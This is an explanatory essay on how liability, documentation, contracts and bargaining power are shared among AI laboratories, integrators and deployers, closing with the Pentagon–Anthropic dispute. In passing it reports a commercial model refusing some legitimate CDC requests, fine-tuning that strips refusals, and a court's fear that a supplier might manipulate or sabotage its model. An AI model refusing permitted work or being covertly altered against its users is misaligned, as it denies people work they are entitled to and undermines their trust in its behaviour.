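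A harder problem is that a list of components doesn't make clear who is responsible for a fault in their combination. During the pogo on Apollo 6, every contractor could have shown that its own part met its specification. CoSAI's closest equivalent to an integrator is a governance committee that, like Marshall, would belong to the customer, in this case the organisation that uses the system. The committee would have an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer, and it would review incidents, keep a register of risks and update suppliers' contracts. CoSAI allows 30 days for assessment, 90 for putting the framework in place and a year for making it routine. A large bank could probably manage that, but a hospital might appoint five people who already have other jobs and have never fine-tuned a model.

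When a company neglects its duty, CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to the law, contracts and each organisation's policies, and it advises customers to agree on both with every supplier. It also lists the evidence a customer should demand, such as a model provider's test results and a cloud company's security audit, but the customer has to obtain it.

The project's scope is also narrower than the tables suggest. CoSAI works on security and expressly excludes safety, bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The framework is therefore better suited to cases where an attacker tampers with the triage assistant than to cases where the assistant misreads "no chest pain" without any tampering.

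### Roles, knowledge and control

BSA, the software industry's trade association, makes a related argument to lawmakers. Its June 2026 paper separates developers, who create models or systems, from integrators, who build a model into an application, and deployers, who use the result. The software firm in the triage example is an integrator. BSA includes fine-tuning in the integrator's role, which avoids CoSAI's confusion over who the fine-tuner is.

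BSA argues that each company's duties should fit what it knows and can do. It describes what each company knows much as Reed and colleagues do, but adds that integrators usually have no direct view of either the original training or the later use. BSA points to privacy law, which distinguishes a company that decides how to use personal data from one that only processes the data on the first company's instructions.

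CoSAI and BSA both mainly represent companies that sell technology. The named contributors and reviewers of CoSAI's paper include staff from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and Intel, and none of the listed affiliations is a hospital. CoSAI notes that the paper doesn't necessarily represent its members' views. BSA assigns its longest list of tasks to deployers, who are often its industry's customers. They are to check that a use matches the intended one, arrange human oversight, review outputs, take complaints and assess how real conditions affect performance. The list may still be right, since a ward manager can see things that an AI laboratory cannot, but a hospital that helped to write it might have added a duty for the laboratory to respond when deployers contact it.

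Both papers are based on the principle that firms should be responsible for what they control. This principle has considerable merit, because a firm that has to guarantee something it can't inspect will either ignore the duty or refuse to sell. Reed and colleagues' test of knowledge and control is based on the same idea.

Organizations partly choose how much they know and control. Marshall gained a detailed view of Douglas's factory by sending people there. An AI laboratory can likewise choose how much to learn about its customers' products, but tying its duties to its knowledge would discourage it from learning, as the ruling in Garcia's case may already do. Better rules might change the present distribution of knowledge, which BSA treats as a fact to which the rules should adapt.

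It would be better to give the duty to whichever party could get the missing information most easily. A laboratory that plans to update a hosted model can tell a thousand customers with almost no effort. Without notice, each of those customers would have to run tests every day in case something had changed.

Some faults will still get through because they arise from a combination that nobody controls. BSA's paper has no rule for these faults and no enforcer. A framework can help companies cooperate, but it can't force an unwilling one to share a test result, so its duties must also be written into a law or a contract.

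### What passes between the firms

A model card is a laboratory's description of a model's purpose, tests and known limits. A system card usually covers the safeguards around the model too. CoSAI wants model providers to supply training-data documentation, tests for bias, and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The EU's Annex XII sets a shorter minimum list, which leaves out safety test results. A card still describes the model before fine-tuning, so the software firm can use it to decide what to test but still needs to run the tests.

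A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's policy excludes uses "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a policy is a little like the voltage rating on Apollo 13's switches, because it states the conditions under which the supplier vouches for its product. But a policy is vaguer than a rating, and it protects the supplier as well as the user. A hospital that uses a model in ways the policy excludes may bear the risk itself.

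The same order describes a small mismatch that no such document prevented. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic had a separate version for national security customers with different safeguards. The company worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The commercial model had worked as designed, but it was the wrong version for that customer. A triage firm could make the same mistake if a laboratory sells several versions under one name. A refusal would matter more in an emergency department.

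An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. Suppose a court orders the software firm to pay a family €1 million because of a defect in the base model. If the laboratory has given an indemnity for such defects, it reimburses the firm. But software contracts often cap what a supplier owes, for instance at the past year's fees, and the size of the cap can matter more than the wording of the indemnity. If the firm paid €60,000 in fees and the cap is enforceable, the firm bears the other €940,000.

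Customers need enough notice of a model change to prepare for it. If the laboratory withdraws a hosted model on 30 days' notice, but the software firm needs 42 days to fine-tune the replacement and have doctors test it, the firm must spend 12 days either selling an untested assistant or offering none. CoSAI asks model providers to document versions and changes but sets no minimum notice. A good contract would also require the laboratory to keep the old model running until the customer had tested the new one, although this costs the laboratory more than sending notice. The Argentine start-up Belo had no such protection when it lost access to Claude without warning.

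After a patient's death, investigators would need logs showing what the nurse typed, which version of the assistant answered, and what it said. The hospital, the software firm and the AI laboratory may each hold part of these logs. The contract should specify who keeps which logs, for how long, and who may read them. Denying the laboratory access protects patients' privacy, but then the laboratory won't learn about a fault unless somebody reports it.

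### How much the laboratories disclose

A small firm that can't negotiate for private documents has to rely on what laboratories publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how openly they describe their models, from the training data to the effects of use.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
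| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Some of that fall may be because the researchers rewrote many of the criteria and added companies. But every company they named as scoring lower had also been in the 2024 edition. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

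Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure. A European firm that fine-tunes a model needs that number to know whether it has crossed the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute, so without it the firm's legal position is unclear.

Companies were more open about tests of their models, but outsiders often could not repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A software firm choosing a base model for triage would want to know whether the model had already seen the questions in a medical exam, because a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

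Downloading the weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but averaged only 30, so their customers can alter the models freely while knowing rather little about how they were made.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored better than those that sell to consumers. Wan and colleagues also found higher scores among companies that prepared their own reports, so effort explains part of the difference. Still, the pattern is consistent with business customers getting answers because they ask. The scores predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, which may have led companies to disclose more since. They also count only public information, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

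### The small firm's bargaining power

The software firm would like better documents, a higher cap and longer notice, but the laboratory has little reason to grant them to one small customer. Cen and colleagues attribute this to dependence, since a supplier of something scarce, such as a model or computing power, can set the terms of access for everyone downstream. Of the roughly 9,700 organisations on their map of the supply chain, only about 4,500 have three or more entries in the data.

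These counts suggest many small customers around a few suppliers, but they are not market shares. The map is densest around the large providers because the search began with them, and it omits private deals. A triage firm with a dozen customers might not appear at all, which would suggest low visibility but not show exactly how much bargaining power it has.

The software firm could threaten to leave the laboratory, but hosted fine-tuning makes leaving expensive. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* analyses an arrangement in which the firm first pays to clean its data. The firm then pays the laboratory for fine-tuning, usually by the amount of data, and for each use of the finished model, usually by the amount of text the model takes in and produces.

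If the firm leaves, it keeps its data but not the fine-tuned weights. It must pay another laboratory to train a new version and then repeat every test.

The paper models this arrangement as a game between one laboratory and two competing downstream firms, each pursuing profit, and works out how three policies would affect them. Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay.

| Policy | Consumer surplus | Laboratory's profit | Downstream firms' profits |
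|---|---|---|---|
| More competition on price | Rises only if computing or data-cleaning costs are high | Can rise or fall | Can rise |
| Subsidies for computing | Rises only if those costs are low | Can rise | Can rise |
| More competition on quality | Always rises | Rises | Fall |

The result for prices is surprising because lower prices normally help customers. But they can also make it less worthwhile to improve the product. To illustrate the paper's reasoning with invented figures, suppose the software firm could spend €60,000 cleaning more triage records, and the better assistant would attract 15 more hospitals. At a profit of €5,000 per hospital, the work brings in €75,000 and is worth doing. If a price war cuts the profit to €3,000 per hospital, the work brings in only €45,000, so the firm doesn't do it.

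The case for competition on quality assumes that buyers can judge quality. Hospitals would notice that an assistant was slow, but not that fine-tuning had removed some of its refusals. Publishing results from a common triage test would help, and would reward the firms that did the testing. It would also reduce the profits of the downstream firms, which have to pay for the tests.

The model has limits as a guide to safety. It includes only one laboratory, so neither firm can threaten to go elsewhere, and the model can't show how much a rival supplier would improve their terms. Consumer surplus also measures the buyer's gain, but in triage the hospital buys the product and the patient bears the harm. In the model, as computing gets cheaper, the laboratory's profit rises and the downstream firms' profits, including the software firm's, may fall, so cheaper AI won't necessarily leave them more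 to spend on doctors' time.

### What the Pentagon could demand

A very large buyer has more choice. NASA could impose terms on the Saturn V's contractors because it paid for nearly everything they did. The US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has tried to impose terms on AI laboratories.

In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had already obtained much of what a hospital would want:

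- Once a model was running on its systems, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down.
- Before a new model went into use, the department and outside cloud companies tested it themselves. Anthropic did not supervise the tests.
- Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores either.

These terms gave the buyer a fixed version and a chance to reject its replacement, which few customers of a hosted model have. They also left Anthropic with no way to enforce its usage policy or check that the department complied.

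The dispute was about that policy. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had plenty of other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it.

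Each side had a serious argument. A supplier knows how its product can fail, and a limit on autonomous weapons resembles a switch maker's statement that its part is good for 30 volts. The limit on surveillance rested more on a judgement about law and politics, where there is less reason to give a company's view special weight. On the other side, an army can't easily run an operation if it has to ask a supplier's permission. An official said in a declaration that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for exceptions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

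The department then used its power as a customer, and a good deal more:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 1 May | The department announces agreements with eight other companies |
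| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules the measures unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under another law |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The eight companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DW quotes the department's statement that their technology would be for "lawful operational use", so the department seems to have got these companies to accept roughly the wording that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, though it allowed itself six months to do so, whereas in 1965 Rees could not replace North American in time to save the schedule.

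OpenAI accepted the broad wording but kept some technical control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause permitting use "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI says it provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software around them, and can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but OpenAI was a competitor that was replacing his company.

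On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more control over a running system than Anthropic had, because a filter can block a request in the middle of an operation and a usage policy can't. The Pentagon therefore seems to have objected more to a supplier insisting on written limits than to a supplier being able to interfere, although refusals trained into the model may have worried it too.

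The courts disagreed about that worry. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its model. She noted that a senior official had written to Amodei the day after the designation that "we are very close here". She also said that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not try to cut Anthropic off from everyone else.

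The appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

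The fear is more plausible than Lin's findings might suggest, because a supplier that can't change the current model can still train the next one to behave differently. But the department tested each new model before using it, and could have kept the old one if it disliked the results. Those tests seem better suited to the risk than a ban on the supplier.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it. Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work.

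A national health service could copy the useful part of the Pentagon's contract by insisting on a fixed version of each triage assistant and the right to test any replacement before it is introduced. It could also add notice periods, logs and a higher liability cap. With several laboratories competing for the contract, at least one might agree. But the Pentagon used its choice of suppliers to remove a safety restriction, and a health service under pressure to shorten its queues could do the same. A laboratory that warned against using its model for children might then lose the contract to one that gave no such warning.
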